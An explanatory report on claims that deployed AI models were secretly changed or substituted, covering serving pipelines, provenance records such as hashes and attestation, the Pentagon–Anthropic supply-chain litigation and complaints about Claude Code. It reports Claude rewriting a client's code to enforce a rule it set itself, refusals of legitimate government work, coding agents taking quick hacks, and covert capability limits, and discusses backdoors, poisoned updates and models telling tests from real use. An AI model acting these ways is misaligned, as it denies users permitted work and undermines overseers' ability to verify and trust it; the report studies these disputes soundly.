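# Accusations that an AI system was secretly changed or swapped, and the records that can settle them

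## What can change in a deployed AI system, and what a record can show

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time, drawing each from a list of likely continuations. Few people run the strongest models themselves. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep them on their own servers, and customers reach them through a chat window or an API, which lets other programs send requests. The customer chooses a model by name, sends text and gets text back.

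That arrangement leads to disputes in which users, researchers and governments accuse a company of changing a model after release, answering with a different model from the one named, or hiding what a system wrote. The company denies the accusation or admits part of it, and the accuser cannot inspect the system. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies on the security of hosted models, describes a similar situation in which the customer hands over data and receives claims about which model ran and how many tokens it used.

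### One request, step by step

When a user picks a model in a chat app and asks a question, the message first reaches a router, the software that picks which model answers and often which group of machines runs it. A router can send a request to the wrong machines. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests in early August 2025 and, after a routine change in how the company spread its traffic, 16% in the worst hour of August 31. The menu still offered Sonnet 4 throughout. A router can also pass the question to another model. Requests to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, go to the older Claude Opus 4.8 if they trip Fable 5's safety filters. This happened on about 8% of tasks in one independent tester's runs,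 according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, so the published score for "Fable 5" blended two models.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator puts ahead of the user's message. Users usually can't see it, and the operator can rewrite it in a minute. It belongs to the product layer, the software around the model, which also handles memory, tools and default settings such as reasoning effort, which controls how much hidden working the model does before it answers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists money-saving changes that customers cannot see. Several are made in the product layer: using a cheaper system prompt, reducing reasoning, dropping the earlier turns of a long conversation, or skipping the model and returning a stored answer to a similar question.

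The model then processes the assembled text using its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. An operator could load a retrained version, switch to a smaller model trained to imitate the big one, or attach an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour without altering the main file. Serving a different or altered model under the advertised name is called model substitution. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the motive need not be fraud, since a provider might do this to cut costs but also to move traffic off an overloaded machine.

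The same weights can also run in different number formats. Quantization stores them with fewer digits, which saves memory and money at some risk to quality. Even if the weights don't change, the serving stack (the hardware and software that run the model and return its answers) can do its arithmetic at the wrong precision. Anthropic found such a case in December 2024. Parts of the calculation ran in 16-bit numbers and parts in 32-bit, which gave different results for which token was most probable, and the best token was sometimes left out of the candidates. Engineers added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong ones.

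Last comes sampling. The model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the sampling settings control the draw. Temperature, for instance, sets how far the choice may stray from the likeliest token. An operator can also alter the probabilities themselves. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, writes the alteration as

P′(w) ∝ P(w) · exp(λ · s(w))

where P(w) is the model's own probability for token w, s(w) is a score that the operator assigns to that token, and λ is the strength of the push. Take a model that, when a user asks it to recommend one of two products, names A half the time and B half the time. An operator who sets the scores so that A's probability gets multiplied by 1.6 and B's by 0.4 turns this into 80% and 20%. Now take a second company, which retrained its model until it recommended A 80% of the time with no adjustment at all. The two systems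 give the same answers in the same proportions.

Camargo proves the general version. For any target distribution Q that gives no probability to tokens the original model rules out, the score s(w) = (1/λ) · log(Q(w)/P(w)) turns the original distribution P into exactly Q. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the answers alone, however many they collect, whether a change in behavior comes from the weights or from something the operator added on top. Timing measurements, access to the token probabilities or a look inside the company might reveal the cause. The result is not evidence that any operator has done this.

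The operator may also be several companies. In Zhou and colleagues' scheme, the provider controls the weights, the serving stack and the API, while the developer of an app writes the system prompt and chooses which documents the model reads. The developer may also get access to the model through a reseller. An accuser may therefore be wrong to blame the company whose name is on the model.

### Five accusations

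Most complaints about hidden changes come down to one of five claims.

1. The company changed the weights, or could. The Pentagon's claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after delivery belongs here.
2. Another model answered. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 endpoints at "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of well-known models, and found two services whose "GPT-5" produced answers resembling those of GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3, which are Chinese models.
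3. The company changed the instructions or settings. Developers who said in 2026 that Anthropic had secretly made its coding tool, Claude Code, worse were mostly alleging this.
4. Nobody can trace the output to the system. A hospital or a bank holds an answer and cannot show which model, settings and instructions produced it.
5. Someone altered or withheld the record.

The categories overlap. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it disclosed in the 319-page system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards) that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier AI systems. Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, quoted the passage, which listed changes to the prompt, steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal signals as it runs) and light fine-tuning, which changes the weights. All three would operate under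 the same model name, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Critics called the policy "secret sabotage", and Anthropic backed down almost immediately, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8. In a statement reproduced by Willison, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them for weak points. A hidden safeguard could ship quickly and affect fewer harmless requests. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff". The critics learned of the policy from the system card. Had Anthropic left that paragraph out, a researcher who got a weak answer would have had little reason to suspect a hidden safeguard.

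### Why users misjudge, in both directions

People see changes that did not happen, mainly because the same model can give different answers to the same question. This happens even at temperature zero, where the system always takes the likeliest token, which should remove chance. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, traces the variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. Occasionally the tiny difference changes which token is chosen, and the rest of the answer then diverges. *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, a blog post on this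 work, reports that 1,000 identical requests to one open model in Thinking Machines' test produced 80 different answers, all of which matched for the first 102 tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds the number and version of the graphics chips as causes, and finds the effect worst in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can grow into a different line of argument. Two different answers to the same question are therefore almost no evidence that the model changed.

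Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentProv* that a system prompt added by the provider can distort a model's output so much that even a formal statistical test wrongly indicates that the host swapped the model.

People also miss changes that did happen. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the output of four models from that of their quantized copies, using 10,000 training samples per version, and got accuracies between 48.7% and 51.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Asking the model what it is works no better. Questions about size or number format got correct answers less than 5% of the time, and a one-line system prompt could usually make one company's model identify itself as another's. *API-TAIL* (2026) observes that when a provider sends only a fraction of requests to a cheaper substitute, no single response reveals it.

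The Anthropic faults of 2025 show both kinds of error. Users began complaining in early August. At first Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from ordinary grumbling. Its own evaluations did not detect the problem, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have helped. The users were right that something had gone wrong. Anthropic attributes the problem to bugs alone and says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders cannot confirm that, because only the company can see the servers. Even with full access to them, the company did not know for several weeks that something was wrong.

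### Hash, signature, commitment, transparency log, attestation

A provenance record is evidence of which model, settings and instructions produced an output, or of where a model file came from. Making one involves five techniques from computer security.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. Suppose a hospital wants to run a model on its own machines, and a testing lab has examined the model file and printed its hash, 4b7e…91c0, in a report. When the vendor delivers a file, the hospital's engineer runs the same hash function on it. If the result is 4b7e…91c0, the hospital has the exact file the lab tested. (A common hash function has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, about 10⁷⁷, so nobody expects to find two different files with the same hash.) If the vendor has quantized the weights, or changed just one of them, the engineer will get an unrelated hash,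 such as e02a…6d3f.

A mismatch doesn't show how much changed, since retraining the whole model and correcting a typo in the file's description both produce a completely different hash. A match confirms only the file, so the hospital still has to ask which system prompt the vendor's software adds. If the engineer got the lab's hash from the vendor, which also supplied the file, the vendor could have swapped both.

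A digital signature deals with that last problem. It is a code showing that the holder of a particular key approved a particular file or message. The lab signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature against the lab's public key. How much the signature proves depends on who holds the private key. Song dismisses a provider's signed receipt for its own answers as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". Signatures on API traffic can still be useful, and *AEX* (2026) proposes a scheme in which a trusted issuer signs the link between a request and its answer. This proves that the answer belongs to the request but, by the proposal's own account, doesn't prove exactly which model wrote it.

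Customers of a hosted model cannot hash its weights file, because the provider keeps the file private. The provider can instead publish a commitment, a value that binds it to data it can reveal or prove things about later. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider publishes a hash of its full-precision model on the day of deployment, keeps the weights private, and must later prove, for randomly chosen requests, that the computation fits that model. The proof is needed because the hash alone does not show which model handled a request. Song's version also binds the provider to other details, including the number formats, the hidden prompts and the sampling rule.

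A transparency log is a public list that people can add to, but nobody can alter or remove entries without being noticed. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points to certificate transparency as the existing precedent, which keeps a public record of the certificates used to authenticate websites. If a provider logs its model hashes, somebody can notice if it shows different hashes to different customers, but the provider can still log a false entry on the first day.

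Attestation is a statement, signed by a computer's hardware, about which software the computer is running. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) specifies what such a statement could include for a single answer: the time, the hashes of the question, the answer and the weights, the identity of the device, the quantization level and the version of the serving software. A security chip signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) divides the attestation into a chain of signed statements, with one for the model, one for each input, and one that ties the model, the inputs and the system prompt to the answer. Tampering with the model or any input invalidates the last statement. An outsider still has to trust the chip maker.

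### Same model, or good model?

Disputes often confuse whether a model is the same as before with whether it behaves well, and the two questions need different evidence. A hash can fully establish whether the model is the same, but not whether it behaves well, because a model that gave bad advice in March gives the same bad advice in April with its hash unchanged. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* lists as a common misconception the belief that a full record makes a model trustworthy.

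According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying weights, so a hash of the weights would match. Yet Mythos 5, which only vetted partners may use, will do security work that Fable 5 passes to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests.

In the strict sense, two models are the same if their files match. Zhou and colleagues use a looser definition for hosted services, D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε. Here M\*(x) is the distribution of answers the contracted model would give to a request x, S(x) is the distribution the service actually gives, D measures the distance between them, and ε is an allowance for harmless numerical noise. The customer and the provider have to agree on ε. If it is too small, an honest provider fails because of rounding alone, and if it is too large, a quantized copy passes.

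In November 2026, Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the matchmaking app Keeper, said that Claude had secretly rewritten some of the company's code so that it ignored members' stated skin-tone preferences. Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* reports that he published a code change listing Claude Opus 5.5 as co-author and said the changes affected about 6.5% of members. The accusation does not involve a swap, and nobody disputes which model it was. Anthropic's Edwin Arbus replied that Claude can grow too attached to rules it has set itself during long tasks, a fault the company calls overcaution, and that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". Session logs could show when the rule was added and whether Claude reported it to the team, but they could hardly settle what the training had aimed at. Kozloski also alleged that Claude sabotaged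 a second system, which estimates IQ, but he has not released the logs for that claim.

### Three grades of evidence

Arbus's reply is a company's statement, which is the weakest grade of evidence. It may well be true, and a company caught lying would face consequences, but it gives an outsider nothing to examine.

A record that only the company can read is better evidence. The percentages in Anthropic's 2025 postmortem came from such records, and the dates, the named compiler bug and the awkward admissions make the account more believable than a bare denial. Still, Anthropic chose what to publish. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* calls server logs "self-certifying", because the organisation that writes the log also controls the system that could change it. Unlike a customer, a court or an auditor with real access can make these records much stronger evidence.

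The strongest grade is a record that an outsider can check without the company's permission. The hospital's hash qualifies, provided it came from the lab. The Fable 5 passage is a smaller example. Anthropic rewrote it and noted the rewrite in a changelog dated June 11, but anyone can compare the new text with the copy Willison had posted the day before. This works for documents because people can copy them. For a model's answers, *Beyond Training* (2026) found no vendor that sells a certificate tying each output to its input, weights and hardware. The closest thing it found at Anthropic was a signature on the blocks of reasoning that Claude returns, which leaves out most of the path from question to answer. Customers cannot fill this gap on their own. Zhou and colleagues counted ten cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider, and the provider has to switch on every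 one of them.

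## The Pentagon's claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after delivery

Unlike most people who accuse an AI company of tampering, the Pentagon had the model, Claude, on its own systems. In March 2026 it still labelled Anthropic a risk to national security, partly on the ground that the company might change Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Nobody alleged that Anthropic had ever done so. The dispute was over what the company could do and whether the government could trust it. Two federal courts have since ruled in opposite directions.

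### The contract quarrel

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a dedicated set of models, Claude Gov. The terms of use were looser than the public ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the software could pick a target and launch the strike itself. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the two sides agree on most of it.

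The department did not object to the limits at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. When the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform, that autumn, the department asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two limits. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

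The dispute worsened after an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about the use of Claude in a real operation. According to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative opinion site RedState, press reports that Anthropic put in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about legality or about whether Claude was able to do the job. Before the department took any action, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the government does not dispute this.

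On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from everyone who worked with the department. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats fit together oddly, since one treats Anthropic as a risk and the other as essential. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, attended the meeting. According to her account, which the government accepts, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and never suggested that the models were insecure.

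Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic, and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The government later conceded that no statute allowed him to order the contractor ban. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3 under two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, and Anthropic received the notices the next day.

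### The memorandum of March 2

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the four-page technical case against Claude on the Monday after Hegseth's Friday announcement. He was also the department's negotiator with Anthropic. Department regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation.

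Michael wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or "alter the behavior of the model . . . in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of "drift", in which Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. He said the department would have to run "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

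These accusations depend on different conditions. To disable or alter Claude in mid-operation, Anthropic would need a working connection to the machine running it. Drift, as Michael described it, would require the weights to keep changing after delivery. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. It needs no connection or later change because it would already be in the weights when they arrived, and it could remain there for years on an isolated computer.

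Much of the memorandum was about Anthropic's conduct. Michael wrote that the risk had grown from "potentially manageable" to an "unacceptable national security threat" during the negotiations. His reasons were that Anthropic insisted on its terms, became hostile in the press, questioned the use of Claude in an operation and asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He explained the approval role in a later court declaration, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December 4 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, though a commander might reasonably object to having to make that call under fire. But needing Anthropic's permission under a contract is different from Anthropic being able to alter or shut off Claude itself, and Michael's memorandum offered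 no evidence that Anthropic had that ability.

### Anthropic's technical answer

Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued on March 9. Its main technical witness, head of public sector Thiyagu Ramasamy, described in a declaration to the court how a Claude model gets into the department's systems and what happens to it there.

1. Anthropic hands the model to the department or to a main contractor.
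2. Cloud providers and the department run security tests. They also give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests, though it responds to the department's feedback.
3. Once they approve the model, it goes into use, and from then on it is static. It cannot change on its own. Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and cannot see the department's prompts.
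4. Anthropic cannot patch a model the way a software firm patches a program. It has to train a new one, which replaces the old one whole and goes through the same tests.

Claude Gov includes a feature that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the feature cannot interfere with the answers. The company told the appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch" (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*).

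This is still a company's statement about itself, but it carries more weight than most because the Pentagon's own engineers were in the best position to find any channel from Anthropic into the Pentagon's networks. The government had strong reason to show such a channel to the judge, but it showed none. Michael told the court that the department was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the government never claimed that the audit had found any.

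By the summer, when both sides asked Lin to decide the case without a trial, the government no longer disputed that delivered models are static, that Anthropic cannot access them, or that the department decides when a new version goes into use. Its brief relied on Ramasamy's account of the testing. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

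Ramasamy's answer covers only models that Anthropic has handed over. The commercial version has safeguards that can intervene during use. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran into refusals because it was using that version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. An agency that buys the commercial version depends on Anthropic much more than the Pentagon did.

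### From an off switch to a poisoned update

On March 17 Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would "alter or even shut off" the department's use of Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, on March 24, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. At summary judgment, when a judge can decide a case without trial because the important facts are undisputed, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". They now described the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly train unwanted behaviour into a new version and then deliver it.

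Lin counted the change as one sign that the official reasons were a pretext. It can also be read more charitably, because a litigant who learns that a technical claim is wrong should drop it, and the government's fear of a doctored version predated its arguments in court. Michael's memorandum had already mentioned an "unapproved, vendor-side modification" that might introduce hard-to-detect vulnerabilities.

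The government still lost most of its argument with this shift. A remote off switch, if it existed, would have been specific to Anthropic, but any supplier can poison an update. Lin pointed out that many of the department's IT vendors could slip unwanted functions into their products. To single out Anthropic, the government had to argue that Anthropic deserved less trust than the others. Its evidence was the contract dispute, the statements to the press, the refusals at the CDC and the question about the overseas operation.

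The new theory also fits badly with the ultimatum, in which Hegseth made accepting the department's terms a condition of avoiding the designation. Government lawyers wrote that Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, accepting the terms on February 27 would not have reduced the danger, since a company willing to sabotage a model out of moral conviction would be unlikely to stop because of a clause it had signed.

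The department's other conduct points the same way, though less firmly. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determinations, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. In April, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, then Anthropic's newest model. Lin found these dealings hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The dealings don't prove that the fear was fake, because a buyer can distrust a supplier and still badly want its product. It is harder to explain why Hegseth required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months if he thought it might turn Claude against American troops.

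### Two statutes, two courts

Anthropic had to sue in two places because § 3252 and § 4713 have different routes to review. As Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains, the challenge to the § 3252 designation went to Lin in California, along with the challenges to Trump's and Hegseth's public orders. Challenges under § 4713 go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. Both laws let the government exclude a "supply chain risk", but they define the term differently.

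| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
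| What the law protects | Sensitive national-security systems | Information technology across federal procurement |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Won, August 27, 2026 | Lost 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

Lin read § 3252 as a law about covert acts, not a company's open refusal of a contract term. Congress passed it out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the department's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Even after allowing for the deference that courts owe the government on national security, she found no articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would sabotage anything. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. For example, he had to consider less intrusive measures, but the record contains only boilerplate statements that none were available. She ruled that the government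 had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had denied the company due process.

The Washington court, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case went ahead. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that financial harm to one company weighed less than having judges manage how the department gets vital AI "during an active military conflict". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned at the May hearing whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all.

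Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He found "ample support" for the department's conclusion and began with three facts. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, those restrictions have more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and the argument over the overseas operation left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed. None of these facts involves a remote change to a delivered model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the government had abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates.

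The main legal question was what "manipulate" means. Anthropic argued that the word must imply hostile intent because it appears in a list beginning with "sabotage" and "maliciously". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority answered that the word does not always imply bad intent, and that the law covers what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the reason. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which quotes Anthropic's later petition, reports that the majority defined the word as to "arrange, operate, or control". Under that definition, training Claude to refuse a task counts as manipulating it. RedState quotes Katsas as adding that the court had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions".

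This let the majority uphold one designation without disturbing Lin's ruling on the other. According to 24tv.ua's *Суд дозволив Пентагону заблокувати Anthropic через обмеження Claude*, a Ukrainian report drawing on Ars Technica, the majority did not dispute that "adversary" implies bad intent or that Anthropic had none. The report slightly overstates this by saying the judges agreed with Lin on intent, since the passage it quotes shows only that they did not dispute her finding.

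Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. By the majority's logic, she wrote, a contractor must "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports her view that Congress had foreign saboteurs in mind and not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. (The Clearinghouse's summary has the dissent backwards, with Henderson arguing that Anthropic did fit the definition.)

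The text partly supports the majority. Congress wrote "any person" in the newer law where the older one has "adversary", and different words usually mean different things. A commander whose software refuses an order also has the same problem whether or not its maker meant well. But the majority's reading of "manipulate" as "control" has no obvious limit. Every manufacturer would manipulate everything it makes, and any vendor that leaves out a feature the government wants would begin to look like a supply chain risk.

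The two definitions don't fully explain why the courts differed, because the courts also disagreed about the First Amendment. Lin found that the government was punishing speech, while Katsas found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. Part of that disagreement comes from what each court was reviewing. Lin was also reviewing social media posts by Trump and Hegseth, including one in which Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling".

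Lin and Katsas also described Claude differently, which matters more for the technical claim. Lin treated it as undisputed that the two limits on Claude Gov are purely contractual and that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Both statements can be true if Lin's is about the model already delivered and Katsas's is about the next one. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) similarly quotes the majority as holding that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". But the department would test the next model before using it, and could reject it.

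### The rehearing petition

On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full court. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes its main argument, that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors "into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor". Anthropic also argued that the department failed to give the required notice before the designation. The statute allows a delay when an urgent national-security interest requires immediate action. According to the petition, the majority held that any procedural failings were harmless because hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's mind.

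Two days later, *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it meant to address. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reported on October 20 that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national-security officials and a group of Catholic theologians had urged the court to take the case. On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

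The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. Morse notes that since 2018 the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases. Meanwhile the § 4713 designation stands, so despite Anthropic's victory in California, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

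### What comparing hashes would settle

Suppose the department's testers had recorded the hash of Claude Gov's weights file when they approved the model. Before an operation, a technician could compute the hash of the file on the server that will run it. A match would show that nobody had altered the weights since then, which would refute the claim that Anthropic changed the model after delivery. It would also rule out drift in Michael's sense, because new data cannot degrade weights that have not changed. The check takes minutes, and the department would compute both hashes itself, so it would not have to trust Ramasamy, Anthropic or anyone else.

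Lin's order describes the department's tests and its audit but mentions no such comparison. By the time she ruled, nobody needed one because the government had conceded the point. In the first week of March, a comparison would have quickly shown whether that part of Michael's memorandum was true.

A matching hash would show only that the file was unchanged, so a contractor could still change the system prompt or the serving stack. A mismatch would not show who had changed the file, and it could result from sabotage or from a cloud provider loading a quantized copy to save memory. A hash also cannot show that there is no off switch. To check for one, an engineer has to identify the server's outside connections, cut them, and see what happens to Claude.

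The comparison cannot detect a backdoor trained in before delivery, because the backdoor would be part of the approved file. Detecting it depends on tests, which are bad at finding rare behaviours. If a trigger turns up by chance in one realistic prompt out of 100,000, testers who try 10,000 prompts will miss it about 90% of the time, since (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 is roughly 0.90. They would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of hitting it. A competent saboteur would choose a rarer trigger, such as a phrase that no tester would think to type.

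Lin noted that the government offered no evidence that the department's testing would miss a planted vulnerability. That lack of evidence was enough to decide a lawsuit, but it does not show that the testing would catch one. The government's fear, which Lawfare describes as a fear of undisclosed guardrails built into the product, is therefore worth taking seriously. But a backdoor that Anthropic planted to enforce its two limits would have to activate during autonomous strikes or mass surveillance, which are exactly the situations a suspicious tester would simulate. The testing would miss it only if the model could distinguish a simulation from real use.

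Anthropic's training data, training code and training logs would be better evidence. An outside auditor with access to them could look for signs of tampering, though finding none would not be conclusive either. The department would need the same access to every other AI supplier's records, because it has conceded that their models are equally opaque.

The remaining dispute is over the limits Anthropic openly places on Claude's use. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, wrote for the America First Policy Institute, which sides with the government, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Both sides agree about what Anthropic did, so a hash or signature can't settle their disagreement over who should decide how the military uses Claude.

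The department could, however, measure one part of the disagreement by giving Claude Gov a few thousand tasks that it considers lawful, including simulated strikes, and counting the refusals. The result would show whether a system built on the current model would "fail to engage", the fear that Katsas found reasonable. If Claude refused too often, the department could buy another model, as Lin said it was always free to do. The government replied that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of products that its contractors buy from subcontractors. Lin answered that existing rules on subcontractors seem to cover this, and that Michael never raised the problem in his memorandum.

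## Complaints that Claude Code was secretly made worse

The Pentagon could have settled part of its dispute by comparing two hashes. Developers who use Claude over the internet have no file to hash, so when its work seems to get worse, that work is nearly their only evidence. Similar disputes go back at least to GPT-4.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

By the summer of 2023 many users were sure that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse, perhaps to save money. OpenAI denied it. Then *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove the users right. The researchers asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* brought these figures to a wide audience.

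All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". On a list of primes, a model that always guesses "prime" scores 100% and one that always guesses "composite" scores zero, though neither can do the task. Even when the March version listed the factors to check, it didn't check them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that OpenAI's regular fine-tuning had changed the model's behaviour, meaning what it does with a given prompt, and that the original study gave no evidence of lost ability.

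Chen and colleagues later used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, but the June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, and always answering "composite" would score 50%. These composites were easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which had no factors below 30. They included even numbers, which the March version could recognize as composite. The June version had also stopped following the instruction to think step by step, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

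Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that this was a real loss for anyone whose prompts relied on the instruction. But OpenAI sold the two versions as dated snapshots under separate labels, so the study did not show that the company had changed anything in secret. Willison, who doubted that GPT-4 had declined, made the more lasting complaint that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here". He repeated the remark on his blog in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced* (2023).

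### The spring of 2026

Claude Code runs on the developer's computer, where it reads and edits files and runs commands. At each step, it calls Claude on Anthropic's servers. By early March 2026, users were complaining about Claude Code often enough that Anthropic started investigating. They said that Claude ignored instructions, gave up early and chose quick hacks over proper fixes.

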